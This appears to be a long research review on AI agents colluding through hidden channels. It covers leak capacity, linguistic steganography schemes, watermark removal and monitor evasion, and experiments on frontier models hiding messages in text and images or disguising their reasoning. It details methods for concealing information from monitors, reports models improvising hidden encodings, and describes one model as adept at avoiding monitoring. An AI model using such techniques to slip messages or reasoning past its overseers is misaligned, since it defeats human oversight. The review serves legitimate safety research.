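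Receivers seldom act blindly, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose 5% of customers are about to default, and the debt collector gains 100 by demanding immediate repayment from one of them but loses 10 by demanding it from anyone else. Making the demand of everyone would lose 4.5 per customer on average, so the collector makes it of no one. With the leaked bit, the collector can make the demand only of the defaulters and earn an average of 5 per customer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the collector could always have hurt the same people at a loss, and the bit only made doing so profitable.

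### A small signal can select a whole plan

Schroeder de Witt traces the idea that a tiny signal can have large effects to Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974), published a year after Lampson's note. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Aumann let players receive private signals about a random event before they move and base their moves on those signals. If no player then gains by changing strategy alone, the strategies form a correlated equilibrium.

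Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, go through one of Aumann's examples. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Without signals, the best equilibrium gives each player 14/3, or about 4.67. With signals, a device picks A, B or C with equal probability. It tells the row player only whether it picked A, and the column player only whether it picked C. The row player chooses Bottom on A and Top otherwise, while the column player chooses Right on C and Left otherwise. The cells worth (7, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 7) each come up a third of the time, and the worthless bottom right cell never does, so each player averages 5. Neither player gains by choosing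 differently. For example, a row player who hears "not A" expects 4 from Top, 3.5 from Bottom and 1.5 from Middle.

Each signal carries about 0.92 bits, which is enough because both players already know the plan and the signal only selects which part of it they carry out. Two bits can likewise select one of four prepared plans, however elaborate they are.

The parallel with hidden messages is loose, because Aumann's signals come from a neutral device and not from a player who has read a confidential file. Forges and Ray point out that such signals can't improve on Nash equilibrium in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The signals also can't help firms in one standard model of competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce, demand is linear and unit costs are constant. A signal is useful to both sender and receiver only if they have some common interest.

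### When limiting the bits is enough

According to Schroeder de Witt, a small leak should do only limited harm if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender isn't strategic, the two parties lack the shared knowledge to single out the same damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact available to them.

An owner who wants credit scores can write an ordinary program that leaks them, and Moskowitz and Kang assume such a planted program in one of their examples. Schroeder de Witt therefore seems too generous in treating ordinary programs as safer because they have no reason to prefer a credit score to any other part of the file. An agent, by contrast, can choose which fact to leak after reading the file, so nobody has to foresee which one will matter. It is also hard to show that a trained model isn't strategic, because there is no complete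 specification of its behaviour to check it against.

Ruling out shared knowledge looks no easier. Two models trained on much the same text would presumably agree that a coming default matters. They would still need to arrive at a common way to encode it, which is a separate problem.

Limiting capacity works well when the harm is spread over many bits. At one bit per message, leaking the whole 16,000-bit file would take 16,000 messages. Limiting capacity works much less well against a single damaging fact, and keeping it below the fact's entropy isn't enough. In the example with 5% defaulters, the threshold is 0.29 bits per customer. A sender could stay under it by reporting only half of the defaulters, chosen at random. That takes about 0.17 bits per customer, and every name reported is correct. Schroeder de Witt also gives a stricter requirement, that the channel must carry almost no information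 about the damaging fact, and this version holds up. Fixed message templates can come close to meeting it. Pandey and colleagues used a restricted interface to limit the leak about an evenly split yes-or-no fact to at most about 0.03 bits.

### Is this only compression?

Schroeder de Witt accepts that the agents can be described as compressing the file, with their shared knowledge as a codebook, which information theory has always allowed for. The danger, on this account, lies in what the compression keeps. A strategic sender keeps whatever does the most harm, rather than trying to preserve the file as ordinary compression does.

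The reply doesn't settle how much of the argument is new. Moskowitz and Kang had already warned that capacity is of little use for judging short, sensitive messages. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers have long measured leaks by what an adversary gains, but says their models require someone to specify the gain in advance, whereas agents can choose the target themselves. However, the measure from Issa and colleagues doesn't require knowing the target. It takes the worst case over every possible fact, and it stays the same even if the adversary picks the fact after seeing the leak. The argument's remaining contribution is mainly a warning to designers who treat a limit on bits as a limit on damage, and Schroeder de Witt presents it as a reinterpretation of confinement, not as a new theory of communication.

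### Do stronger models help the monitor as much?

A more capable monitor can interpret messages better, probe the agents more cleverly and find more of their channels, but Schroeder de Witt expects the agents to gain more from greater ability than the monitor does. They can disguise what a message means and authenticate their messages so that a monitor posing as a partner gets no answer. If the monitor narrows the channel, they can use what is left to send the most damaging fact. Greater ability also helps them invent channels and agree on how to use them.

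This argument concerns only the direction of change, not how fast either side improves. It also leaves out a point in the monitor's favour. If a fact stands out clearly enough for two agents to settle on it without discussion, a third model with the same knowledge should be able to identify it too. The customer could ask such a model which yes-or-no facts would do the most harm, and remove whatever reveals them before the service sees the file. That would work for a diagnosis unrelated to the task, but not for the default, because a service can't plan repayments without seeing the income and debts that reveal it.

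## Text-hiding schemes built by people

People have been writing programs that hide messages in text since the 1990s. These programs give a rough upper limit on how well a language model could hide messages unaided, because a program can read word probabilities directly. The limit is only rough because a model can also choose what to write about, which most of these programs don't do.

### Coded word lists and synonyms

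*Hiding the Hidden* (Chapman and Davida, 1997) presented NICETEXT, a program that turned encrypted data into something resembling English. The program took sentence patterns from an existing text and filled each slot with a word of the right type, using the next few bits of the encrypted data to choose the word. One of its dictionaries had more than 200,000 words in over 6,000 types. The receiver needed the same dictionary to turn the words back into bits.

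In one example, 704 bits became about 280 words in the style of Federal Reserve testimony, or about 2.5 bits per word. One sentence begins, "Mostly, I am sustainable that the Transitory Open Boost Software might issue". Such text might get past an automatic filter but not a human reader. Chapman and Davida suggested that a sender could pass it off as a very long computer-generated love poem.

Synonym substitution starts from sensible text and changes only a few words, as in the crates example. The main difficulty is finding interchangeable words. Chang and Clark (2014), in *Practical Linguistic Steganography using Contextual Synonym Substitution*, describe the first such system, from 1999, which accepted only words that share all their meanings. This rule excluded about 70% of its dictionary. Even a correct synonym can clash with its surroundings, as "large" would if it replaced "big" in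 "big brother".

Chang and Clark's program checked each word swap against Google's counts of short word sequences and kept the swaps that fitted. It could hide about two bits per sentence, compared with 0.67 in earlier systems. Thirty native speakers rated sentences from 1 (poor English) to 4 (perfect English). The originals averaged 3.67, the program's versions 3.33 and versions with random swaps 2.82. Some of the program's mistakes were glaring. In one sample, a politician's comments "cost of wider interest to our readers", with "cost" evidently replacing "were" or "are".

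When Chang and Clark used the program to swap about 150 words in each of 1,000 British texts, the mix of common and rare words hardly changed. Counting words would therefore have revealed less than reading the texts. But this was one simple statistic, averaged over all the texts, so a better test might still detect the swaps.

### Arithmetic coding

A language model largely solves the problem of awkward words, because it can propose several natural continuations at each step. The sender still has to link these words to bits without changing how often each one turns up. An older method, the Huffman code, gives common words short codes and rare words long ones. The first three columns below come from an example in Chang and Clark, and the last shows what happens when the hidden bits are random:

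| Word | Usual probability | Code | Probability with hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| project | 69% | 0 | 50% |
| task | 25% | 10 | 25% |
| labor | 5% | 110 | 12.5% |
| undertaking | 1% | 111 | 12.5% |

"Undertaking" now turns up more than twelve times as often as it should, which a monitor with enough text would notice.

Arithmetic coding avoids this because a word doesn't have to stand for a whole number of bits. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) combined it with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The sender treats the payload as a binary fraction between 0 and 1 and gives each possible next word a stretch of that range as wide as its probability. In the earlier weather example, "grey" gets 0 to 0.5, "overcast" 0.5 to 0.8, "gloomy" 0.8 to 0.95 and "cloudy" the rest. A payload that begins 101 lies between 0.625 and 0.75, so the sender writes "overcast". The sender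 then divides the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8 among the possible following words in the same way, and continues until only one payload fits.

The receiver runs the same model on the same text and narrows the range step by step. A random payload falls in each word's part of the range as often as the model would normally pick that word, so over a long text the word frequencies stay the same and the payload uses nearly all of the entropy. Using GPT-2's unmodified probabilities, Ziegler and colleagues measured a relative entropy (Cachin's measure of how far the text departs from innocent text) of 0.00000004 nats.

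Text made this way matched GPT-2's writing, but GPT-2's writing didn't always convince people. Ziegler and colleagues showed crowd workers the opening of a news article and asked whether a given sentence was a likely continuation. The text matched the model most closely when it hid about four bits per word. Workers accepted the sentences as readily as real ones only when the researchers restricted GPT-2 to its most likely words, which left room for one bit per word. One cover text, which hid directions to a safe, included the false statement that a North Korean leader was "the first for nearly a thousand years". A better model would make fewer such mistakes.

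### Perfect security and its price

In 2023, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed how to match a model's probabilities exactly. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates their two main theorems, which concern a kind of table called a coupling. The table below is a coupling for the weather example and a two-bit payload. Each cell gives the probability that a particular payload and word occur together.

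| Payload | grey | overcast | gloomy | cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The sender first encrypts the payload with a shared key, so that all four rows are equally likely. It then finds the row for the encrypted payload and draws a word in proportion to the numbers there. For 11, it picks "gloomy" three times in five. Since every column adds up to the word's usual probability, a monitor without the key sees text with the same word probabilities as the model's ordinary output. A receiver who reads "gloomy" knows that the payload is 11, but one who reads "grey" needs later words to tell whether it is 00 or 01.

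By the first theorem, a method is perfectly secure if and only if it works through a coupling. A coupling can still convey nothing, as it would if every row contained the four words in their usual proportions. By the second theorem, the most information is conveyed by the coupling with the lowest entropy, which is roughly the one that concentrates the probability in as few cells as possible. The table above conveys about 1.3 of the 1.65 bits available.

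*Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) notes that finding the best coupling exactly is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient general solution. It also notes that the best approximate method can exceed the minimum entropy by up to one bit, which reduces capacity. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) adds that the 2023 method sometimes delivers wrong bits and is too slow to be practical with a full vocabulary.

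Discop, a simpler scheme by Ding and colleagues, has less capacity but avoids the search. Sender and receiver share a secret random number between 0 and 1 for each word. To send a 0, the sender picks the word whose stretch contains that number. To send a 1, the sender first adds 0.5 to the number, wrapping around to 0 if it passes 1. If the shared number is 0.2, a 0 gives "grey" and a 1 gives "overcast". Because "grey" fills half the range, the two positions always fall on different words, so the choice carries one bit. Two bits would require four different words, but two of the four positions would always fall on "grey". After "The capital of Germany is", both positions nearly always fall on "Berlin", and the sender has to wait for a later word.

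To decode any of these messages, the receiver needs the same model, the same preceding text and the exact words the sender wrote. Xiong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Coverless Linguistic Steganography via Sentence Embedding Space with Global Resynchronization* that one altered token can cause errors in everything after it, because the receiver then calculates probabilities that differ from the sender's. Decoding can fail even on unaltered text if the receiver splits it into different tokens than the sender did.

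### The green-list watermark

A reader needs much less to detect a signal made of many slight preferences. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) presents a watermark of this kind that anyone can use. Before each new token, the software uses the previous token and a secret rule to divide the vocabulary randomly into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the probabilities of the green tokens. Each token gets new lists, so no word is green throughout the text.

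In one of the paper's settings, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and the software multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4 before rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. This watermark mainly affects the output where several words are plausible. If many words would fit equally well, the chance of a green one rises from 25% to 71%. If "Berlin" has a 99% probability and happens to be red, it still comes out about 97% of the time.

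To check a text, a reader with the rule recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, without having to run the model. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, *T* the number of tokens and *G* the number of green ones, the distance from chance is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) ÷ √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

which is the earlier count of matching words, generalised to lists of any size. One short passage in the paper has 36 tokens. By chance nine should be green, but 28 are. That gives *z* = 19 ÷ 2.6, or about 7.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report 7.4 and put the probability of such a result by chance at about six in 100 trillion.

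They also tested 200-token passages with half the vocabulary green. They detected 98.4% of the marked passages using a threshold of *z* = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. Most of the misses were in predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised.

Removing the mark takes a lot of editing, at least in the simplest version, which bans red tokens. Suppose an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 of 1,000 tokens. Each change can turn two tokens red, because it also changes the list for the next token. That would leave 600 green tokens, compared with about 500 in unmarked text, and *z* would still be 6.3. An attacker who doesn't know the lists would leave about 800 green, for a *z* of 19.

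Marks that depend on a longer stretch of text are more fragile. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes versions that derive each list from several preceding tokens. Under a four-token rule, a token counts as evidence only if it and the four before it survive. If a paraphraser replaced 30% of the tokens at random, about half of the evidence would remain under a one-token rule but only 17% under a four-token rule. The 7.3 in the example would fall to about 3.6 under the one-token rule and 1.2 under the four-token rule. Under the four-token rule, the text would have to be about 35 times as long to restore the original confidence.

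### Deployed watermarks after editing

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method, which also uses the preceding words to decide which candidates to favour. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but a rewrite that replaces every word will. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrase and translation among the reasons a text by Claude might have no detectable mark. Neither page gives figures for how often the mark survives such changes. Only approved organisations can use the detector.

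The closest measurement comes from *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*, which used watermark-style preferences to hide three-bit messages in 12 texts and then attacked the texts. The messages mostly survived when synonym swaps or paraphrasing affected up to 5% of the text, but recovery fell quickly beyond that. Shuffling short runs of words did less damage, and recovery was still about 90% or better with a fifth of the text shuffled. An ordinary watermark might survive more editing, since a detector only has to determine whether it is present.

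Without the key, it is hard to tell whether text is watermarked. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, applied a published test to a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked. The test asks the model to copy a sentence containing a string of digits and then choose one of four words. If a watermark is active, the model should consistently favour certain words after some strings. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark in Claude, although the same test detected SynthID-Text on an open model.

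SynthID-Text doesn't mark a word choice if the words just before it have already occurred. Desyatirikov confirmed on open models that if the software also counts words in the prompt as having occurred, copying from the prompt switches the mark off exactly where the test looks for it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's software counts the prompt this way.

In a redesigned test, the model had to assemble the string of digits itself. Claude Fable 5.1 showed strong preferences that depended on the string, while two Claude models that were unmarked at the time did not. Desyatirikov still called the result inconclusive, because Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some strings than for others. An unmarked open model also showed equally strong preferences. After Anthropic began marking the other two Claude models, one of them developed a shift of the same size without refusing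 any requests, which strengthened the case for a watermark. A monitor looking for an unknown code in another agent's messages would usually have less evidence, because no one would have announced that a signal exists and there would be no unmarked related models for comparison.

### Messages that survive a rewrite

Some designers put the hidden message in the meaning of a sentence, which a paraphraser tries to keep. A second scheme in *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates a bit from those numbers. The sender discards drafts until one gives the right bit, which takes two or three attempts on average. Paraphrasing left the bit unchanged in 77% to 92% of long messages, depending on the test, and error correction can correct the rest. The scheme recovered every three-bit message from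 20 texts even after a paraphraser reworked half the material. It needed about a hundredth as much text per bit as the watermark-style scheme.

Xiong and colleagues use sentences that people have already written. Sender and receiver share a large collection of these sentences and sort it by meaning into groups and subgroups. The hidden message determines the group, and the sender picks any sentence in it. A reworded sentence usually still belongs to the same group, and extra coded data helps the receiver correct errors.

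Xiong and colleagues compared this scheme with several others experimentally. STEAD, in the table below, hides the same bits in several places to resist insertions and deletions. Light editing means altering a small share of the words, presumably 5%. An error rate of 50% is no better than guessing. The last column gives the range for five detectors that Xiong and colleagues used to look for hidden messages, and 50% is again chance.

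| Scheme | Bits per token | Errors after light editing | Errors after paraphrase | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 2.47 | 40% | 61% | 60–78% |
| Discop | 0.43 | 29% | 50% | 53–93% |
| STEAD | 0.08 | 42% | 50% | 52–93% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 50–56% |

Arithmetic coding starts with almost 18 times the capacity of the sentence scheme. After light editing, though, correcting the errors would use up nearly all of that capacity and leave about 0.07 bits per token, compared with 0.13 for the sentence scheme. Another method, FSBTS, had 0.36 bits per token, helped by a larger collection of material, but 21% of its bits were wrong after paraphrase.

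The sentence scheme also produced the most fluent text by a standard automatic measure, as expected of sentences written by people. But the payload decides which group the next sentence comes from, so the method does nothing to make each sentence follow from the last. Two logistics agents would have trouble using it to hide a message in a conversation about crates, and a monitor that followed the conversation might well detect the frequent changes of subject.

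### What trained detectors pick up

One detector identified Discop's text with 93% accuracy, even though that text has the same distribution as the model's ordinary output and no detector should be able to tell the two apart. The detectors were probably comparing it with something else. Xiong and colleagues don't describe the texts without hidden messages in their test, but if people wrote them, the detectors could score well by recognising GPT-2's style. That would also explain why the detectors did so badly against the sentence scheme, whose sentences are human-written, and why the best detector did better against Discop than against arithmetic coding, although Discop has the stronger guarantee.

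If so, these scores are a poor guide to how well a detector would find hidden messages between AI agents. All the messages there are already known to be machine-written, so a detector that reacts to machine-written prose would flag the innocent ones too. A useful detector would have to learn from ordinary messages by the same model on the same kind of task.

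## What models manage when asked to hide messages or reasoning

Without a program to do the hiding, a language model has to choose words that carry the hidden content while still writing a sensible text. Researchers have tested this ability mostly by telling models to try it.

Passing a message is the simpler task, because the sender already has the payload, such as a diagnosis, and only needs to get it into the text. In encoded reasoning, a model writes down an intermediate result in a form that readers can't interpret, then uses it to work out the next one. The text may be an obvious code, which a monitor can't read but will notice, or it may look like an answer to an unrelated question. This section calls the first kind openly coded reasoning and the second disguised reasoning. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026)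 reserves the term "steganographic reasoning" for the second kind.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Motwani and colleagues broke the job down into separate skills and tested six models on them, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. These were GPT-4's approximate success rates:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Settle on the same simple code as a copy of itself, without discussion | 56% |
| Settle on the same complex code as a copy of itself | 16% |
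| Encode and decode text in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits | 92% |
| Encode and decode text in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet | 54% |
| Coordinate with a partner through cover text without the monitor noticing | 26% |

GPT-4 could not perform standard encryption with a secret key without a tool for running code. It could write out valid couplings, the tables that perfectly secure schemes use, up to a size of about ten by ten. But it found the most efficient coupling only for two-by-two tables, and even the weather example needed a four-by-four table.

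Scores generally rose with model size and general ability. Motwani and colleagues thought monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably be enough for the models of the time, but warned that colluding models might gain an advantage even over an equally capable monitor. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so its scores are now mainly useful as a baseline.

### Short messages from newer models

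Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2025), in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, asked newer models to hide short messages in their answers to ordinary requests. With no extra help, the models couldn't do this without a monitor noticing. They could succeed when given help such as a scratchpad that the monitor didn't see and a chance to agree on a scheme beforehand. A scratchpad helps considerably because the model can plan the whole encoding there before writing the cover text.

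By July 2026, some models could hide messages without using a scratchpad. Schulz and colleagues switched off the reasoning of eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and gave each a scheme to follow. In one test, the model had to encode ten values from 0 to 4, about 23 bits, in one or two sentences on an unrelated topic. GPT-5-mini acted as the monitor and rated each text from 1 to 10 on whether anything in it seemed to serve another purpose. Several combinations of model and scheme were accurate and had low ratings, and accuracy stayed close to 100% from the first value to the last. GPT-5.5 needed only a description of the task, with no worked examples.

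That is far more than the one bit needed to reveal a diagnosis, but the test made hiding easy. The researchers supplied schemes that used formatting, such as bold type or line breaks, so that a program could insert and check the values. These schemes did not change the wording, so a filter that strips formatting would have deleted the message. The monitor was also a smaller and older model than GPT-5.5, and in these tests it was given only the opening of an answer. The results therefore show that models can follow a hiding rule accurately while writing about something else. They are weaker evidence of how well models can hide a message in wording from a stronger monitor.

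### Why recovery scores can mislead

Most tests count a message as delivered if the receiver names it correctly. If the receiver gets it wrong, the score doesn't show whether the sender failed to hide the message or the receiver failed to find it. To tell these failures apart, Tailor, Pan and colleagues collected 7,200 texts from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash for *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026). Each text was supposed to hide a message using one of six encoding rules. An ordinary program then checked whether the message could be reconstructed from the text, regardless of the receiving model's answer.

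In 168 cases, the message was in the text and the receiver missed it. The models differed widely in how many messages they recovered. On one set of 158 texts that all contained a recoverable message, Gemini recovered 157, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku one. Gemini had written 153 of those texts, so it was mostly reading its own work. On another set of 72 texts, also by Gemini, Claude Haiku recovered five messages with the original instructions and 57 after the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 16 to 30. The lack of that explanation was evidently the main reason Claude Haiku had failed.

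Gemini's messages were hard to find partly because it improvised where to hide them. Several of the rules specified how to turn a message into digits or symbols but not where to put them, and Gemini often hid them in the lengths or first letters of its words. The researchers noticed this only after reading the texts, and they call the finding exploratory. Their added checks found such patterns in 675 of Gemini's 2,400 texts, 23 of Claude Haiku's and eight of GPT-5.4-mini's. These matches are unlikely to be due to chance, because the same checks found none in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages. Under one rule, Gemini recovered 331 of its own 400 messages, although the original checking program had found none of them in the expected form. A monitor that knew the rule but looked only for its most obvious form would also have missed them.

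A correct answer can also overstate how much the text carried, because a receiver that can guess part of the message needs fewer bits from the text. Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden message in 58 texts that Gemini had read correctly. Gemini still gave the original message 44 times and the changed one only four times. It was reading the texts, because when the researchers replaced the whole message, it gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It probably treated the changed letter as a mistake. In one example the edit turned "me" into "ne", which a reader expecting an English word would naturally correct. Random bits would be a stricter test because the receiver couldn't guess them.

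Some failures came from the length of the text and had little to do with hiding. One rule required every other sentence to begin with the next letter of the message, so a five-letter word needed at least nine sentences. GPT-5.4-mini followed the rule completely in only 17 of 400 texts, but 337 of the other 383 were too short. Asking for longer answers might have raised the score considerably.

The study measures whether the message is recoverable, whether it appears openly in the text, and whether the receiver finds it, but not whether a monitor would become suspicious. The improvised schemes may therefore be easier to notice than they sound.

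### Messages in pictures

Tests of the Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 generations have used pictures. Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026), in *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 to draw 50 pictures, each hiding a short message, and let it choose the method. Fable draws by writing code that sets the exact position, size and colour of every object. In one picture, the heights of 40 stars over a lake spell out a sentence of 40 letters and spaces.

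Fable usually chose the same method. In 33 of the 50 pictures, it used the heights of similar objects to stand for letters, and 23 of those pictures showed a city skyline at night. *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that a fresh copy of Fable, which saw each picture but not the code or the method, recovered 39 of the 50 messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44.

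GPT-4 and its copy settled on the same simple code about half the time. Fable and its copy had not agreed on a code beforehand, but the copy could usually work out the method from the picture. Part of the reason is that a picture can vary much more than a sentence without looking odd. A star can be drawn at dozens of different heights, while a word may have only one or two good substitutes.

The researchers also helped the readers by telling them to look for a hidden message and letting them use programming tools to measure the picture. Dellinger reports that one user needed quite leading prompts before either model noticed the message in the stars. A monitoring model that isn't looking for a message might therefore miss one it could decode if asked.

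### Reasoning in disguise

Showing that a model reasons through hidden notes is harder than showing that it can hide a message, because the model may not need the notes. Suppose it has to add up a string of 0s and 1s and report, after each digit, whether the total so far is odd or even. It could work out all the answers internally and then encode them in its text. The text would contain every intermediate result, but the model wouldn't have used the text to work them out.

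Schulz and colleagues therefore compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy when it had to answer without writing anything first. Only an improvement over this baseline suggests that the hidden notes were useful. They also used a task that is difficult to do silently, a shell game with a ball under one of five cups. Each move either shifts every cup one place along or swaps two pairs of cups, and the order of the moves matters. If the ball starts in the first position, a shift followed by a swap brings it back there, but a swap followed by a shift takes it to the third. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a language model can track the ball silently only up to some number of moves, and for longer sequences it has to write down where the ball is.

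When ordinary chat questions served as cover, no model beat its baseline on the shell game by disguising its reasoning. The models recorded the ball's first few positions correctly and then did no better than chance. They had presumably worked out those first positions silently and were only reporting them. Openly coded reasoning helped only GPT-5.5. Nearly all the models could hide values or keep the answer right for a few steps, but none could sustain a long calculation inside a text about something else.

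Zolkowski and colleagues had earlier reported a small success with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on a task that required tracking a state as it changed step by step. The model gave the correct final answer 72.1% of the time without encoding, 75.6% when told to hide its steps in the first letters of sentences, and 75.5% when told to hide them in word counts. They interpreted the higher scores as an early sign of encoded reasoning.

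GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. They noticed that the instructions for encoding also explained the task more fully than the baseline prompt did. To allow for this, they added a second baseline with the same explanation but no request to hide anything. The results for Qwen3-235B, one of the two models that improved clearly, show how much difference this made:

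| Instructions | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Original baseline | 58.0% |
| Baseline with the fuller explanation | 65.4% |
| Hide the steps in word counts | 65.6% |
| Hide the steps in first letters | 70.0% |

The fuller explanation accounts for all of the apparent benefit of word counts and more than half that of first letters. The remaining gap for first letters was nearly five points, and it persisted in a second run with about four times as much data. But the texts didn't contain the steps. Decoding the first letters gave the right state only 33% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because the model seldom began its sentences with words that meant anything under the scheme. Answers whose letters fitted the scheme better were no more likely to be correct.

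Writing extra text before the result didn't explain the gap either. On the longest sequences, the model answered 58.3% correctly with the first-letter instruction. When asked to write an ordinary answer before the result, it answered 48.6% correctly, about the same as with the fuller baseline. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the first-letter instruction made the model work through the problem step by step even though it never used the code, but they haven't tested this. Higher accuracy after a request to hide reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model did so, unless the reasoning can also be found in the text.

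### Why two easy skills don't combine

Models learn to hide given values, and they learn to calculate in an open code, but doing both together is much harder. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the combination requires too much of a single forward pass, the calculation of limited depth that produces each token. To pass a message, a model has to express a given value while continuing the cover text. To reason in an open code, it has to read its last result, work out the next and write that down in code, without having to continue a cover text. To disguise its reasoning, it has to do all of this in one pass, reading the last result from the cover text, working out the next, and expressing it in a way that also continues an answer about something else.

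Training experiments support the claim that the combination is the hard part. Schulz and colleagues trained six models on finished examples in which a program had inserted the right values, so the models only had to imitate them. The hidden task was to keep a running total of nine numbers and record the remainder after division by three. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to record 95% of the values correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

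| Model | Passing a message | Disguised reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | 39% correct after 10,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | 52% correct after 21,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | 36% correct after 2,000 |

All six models learned to reason in an undisguised code within 200 training steps. Failure at one disguised task didn't predict failure at another. For example, gpt-oss-120B never mastered the remainder task but learned the shell game in 1,900 steps, slightly more than twice as many as it needed to learn to pass a message in the same format.

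To check whether the successful models used their hidden notes, the researchers changed one value in the notes and let the model continue. If the model was reading the notes, the error should have carried through to the later values. When they changed the first value in Qwen's notes on the remainder task, only 2.5% of the later values followed the error. When they changed the fifth value or a later one, 80% to 95% did. The model could apparently recalculate three or four steps silently and relied on its notes after that. The models that had only received prompts also lost track after the first few steps, which fits the same limit.

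The evidence that disguised reasoning is harder is strong, but the explanation is less certain. The researchers present it as a hypothesis, and no experiment directly measured how much a model can do in one forward pass.

### Covers with room for free choices

If the explanation is right, disguised reasoning should become easier when writing the cover text takes little thought. Schulz and colleagues tested this with a packing puzzle. The model tries 24 combinations of items, chosen more or less at random, for a bag with a weight limit and reports the most valuable one that fits. Whether an item goes into a given attempt is arbitrary, so the model can use that choice to record a result from its disguised reasoning without making the answer worse.

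GPT-5.5 could reason in this disguised way with only instructions and examples. It tracked a hidden odd-or-even total over 24 steps without an error in its notes and gave the right final answer 92% of the time. Without notes, it was right 46% of the time, no better than chance. The other eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, lost track, most within a few steps. Free choices evidently help a great deal, but only if a model is able to use them.

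Training closed much of this gap. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had never reliably learned by trial and error to disguise its reasoning in ordinary answers, but here it learned to do so in about 20 steps. A larger Qwen model adopted the code it had been shown even when training rewarded only the final answer.

The choice of items is a meaning channel, so a paraphraser would have to preserve it. Schulz and colleagues point out that the records of AI agents are full of similarly arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables in a program. In the logistics example, an agent might have the same freedom in choosing the order to check equally urgent crates. The general finding that models struggle to disguise their reasoning is therefore least reassuring for long, repetitive tasks, which are a large part of what agents do.

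However, a sender doesn't always need to disguise its reasoning. The assistant with the health records already has the diagnosis and only has to pass it on. Even a judgement such as whether a customer will default may take few enough steps that a model can do them without writing them down. Disguised reasoning matters more for long calculations or plans that a model can't complete without writing, and these are also the cases where reading its chain of thought helps most.

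### Refusals, weak prompts and inclination

A model may fail an instructed test because it refused to take part. In the tests with ordinary chat questions, Claude models refused so often that Schulz and colleagues left them out. But Claude Sonnet 5 didn't refuse the packing puzzle, and Claude Fable 5.1 hid messages in pictures when asked, so whether a Claude model takes part evidently depends on how the request looks. Since a refusal doesn't measure ability, the missing results shouldn't count as evidence that Claude can't do the task.

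Weak prompting is harder to rule out. Schulz and colleagues describe their results as upper limits on what models can learn, since they asked for the behaviour outright, supplied examples and chose simple calculations. But they applied their strongest methods mostly to small and medium-sized models. They only prompted the leading models, and in each setting only the more capable model succeeded. GPT-6 has since replaced GPT-5.5, and training a model of that generation in the same way might produce a different result. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as excellent at avoiding monitoring. That is a broader ability than hiding reasoning in text, but it is a reason not to assume that the older results still hold.

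*Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, published on December 4, 2026, examines how to tell whether a model can hide its reasoning. It looks for signs in transfer learning, which is how training on one task changes performance on another. An indirect sign could be useful when a model refuses or deliberately performs badly. It would still need to be checked against models whose ability is already known, such as those that Schulz and colleagues trained, because skills can transfer for reasons unrelated to hidden reasoning.

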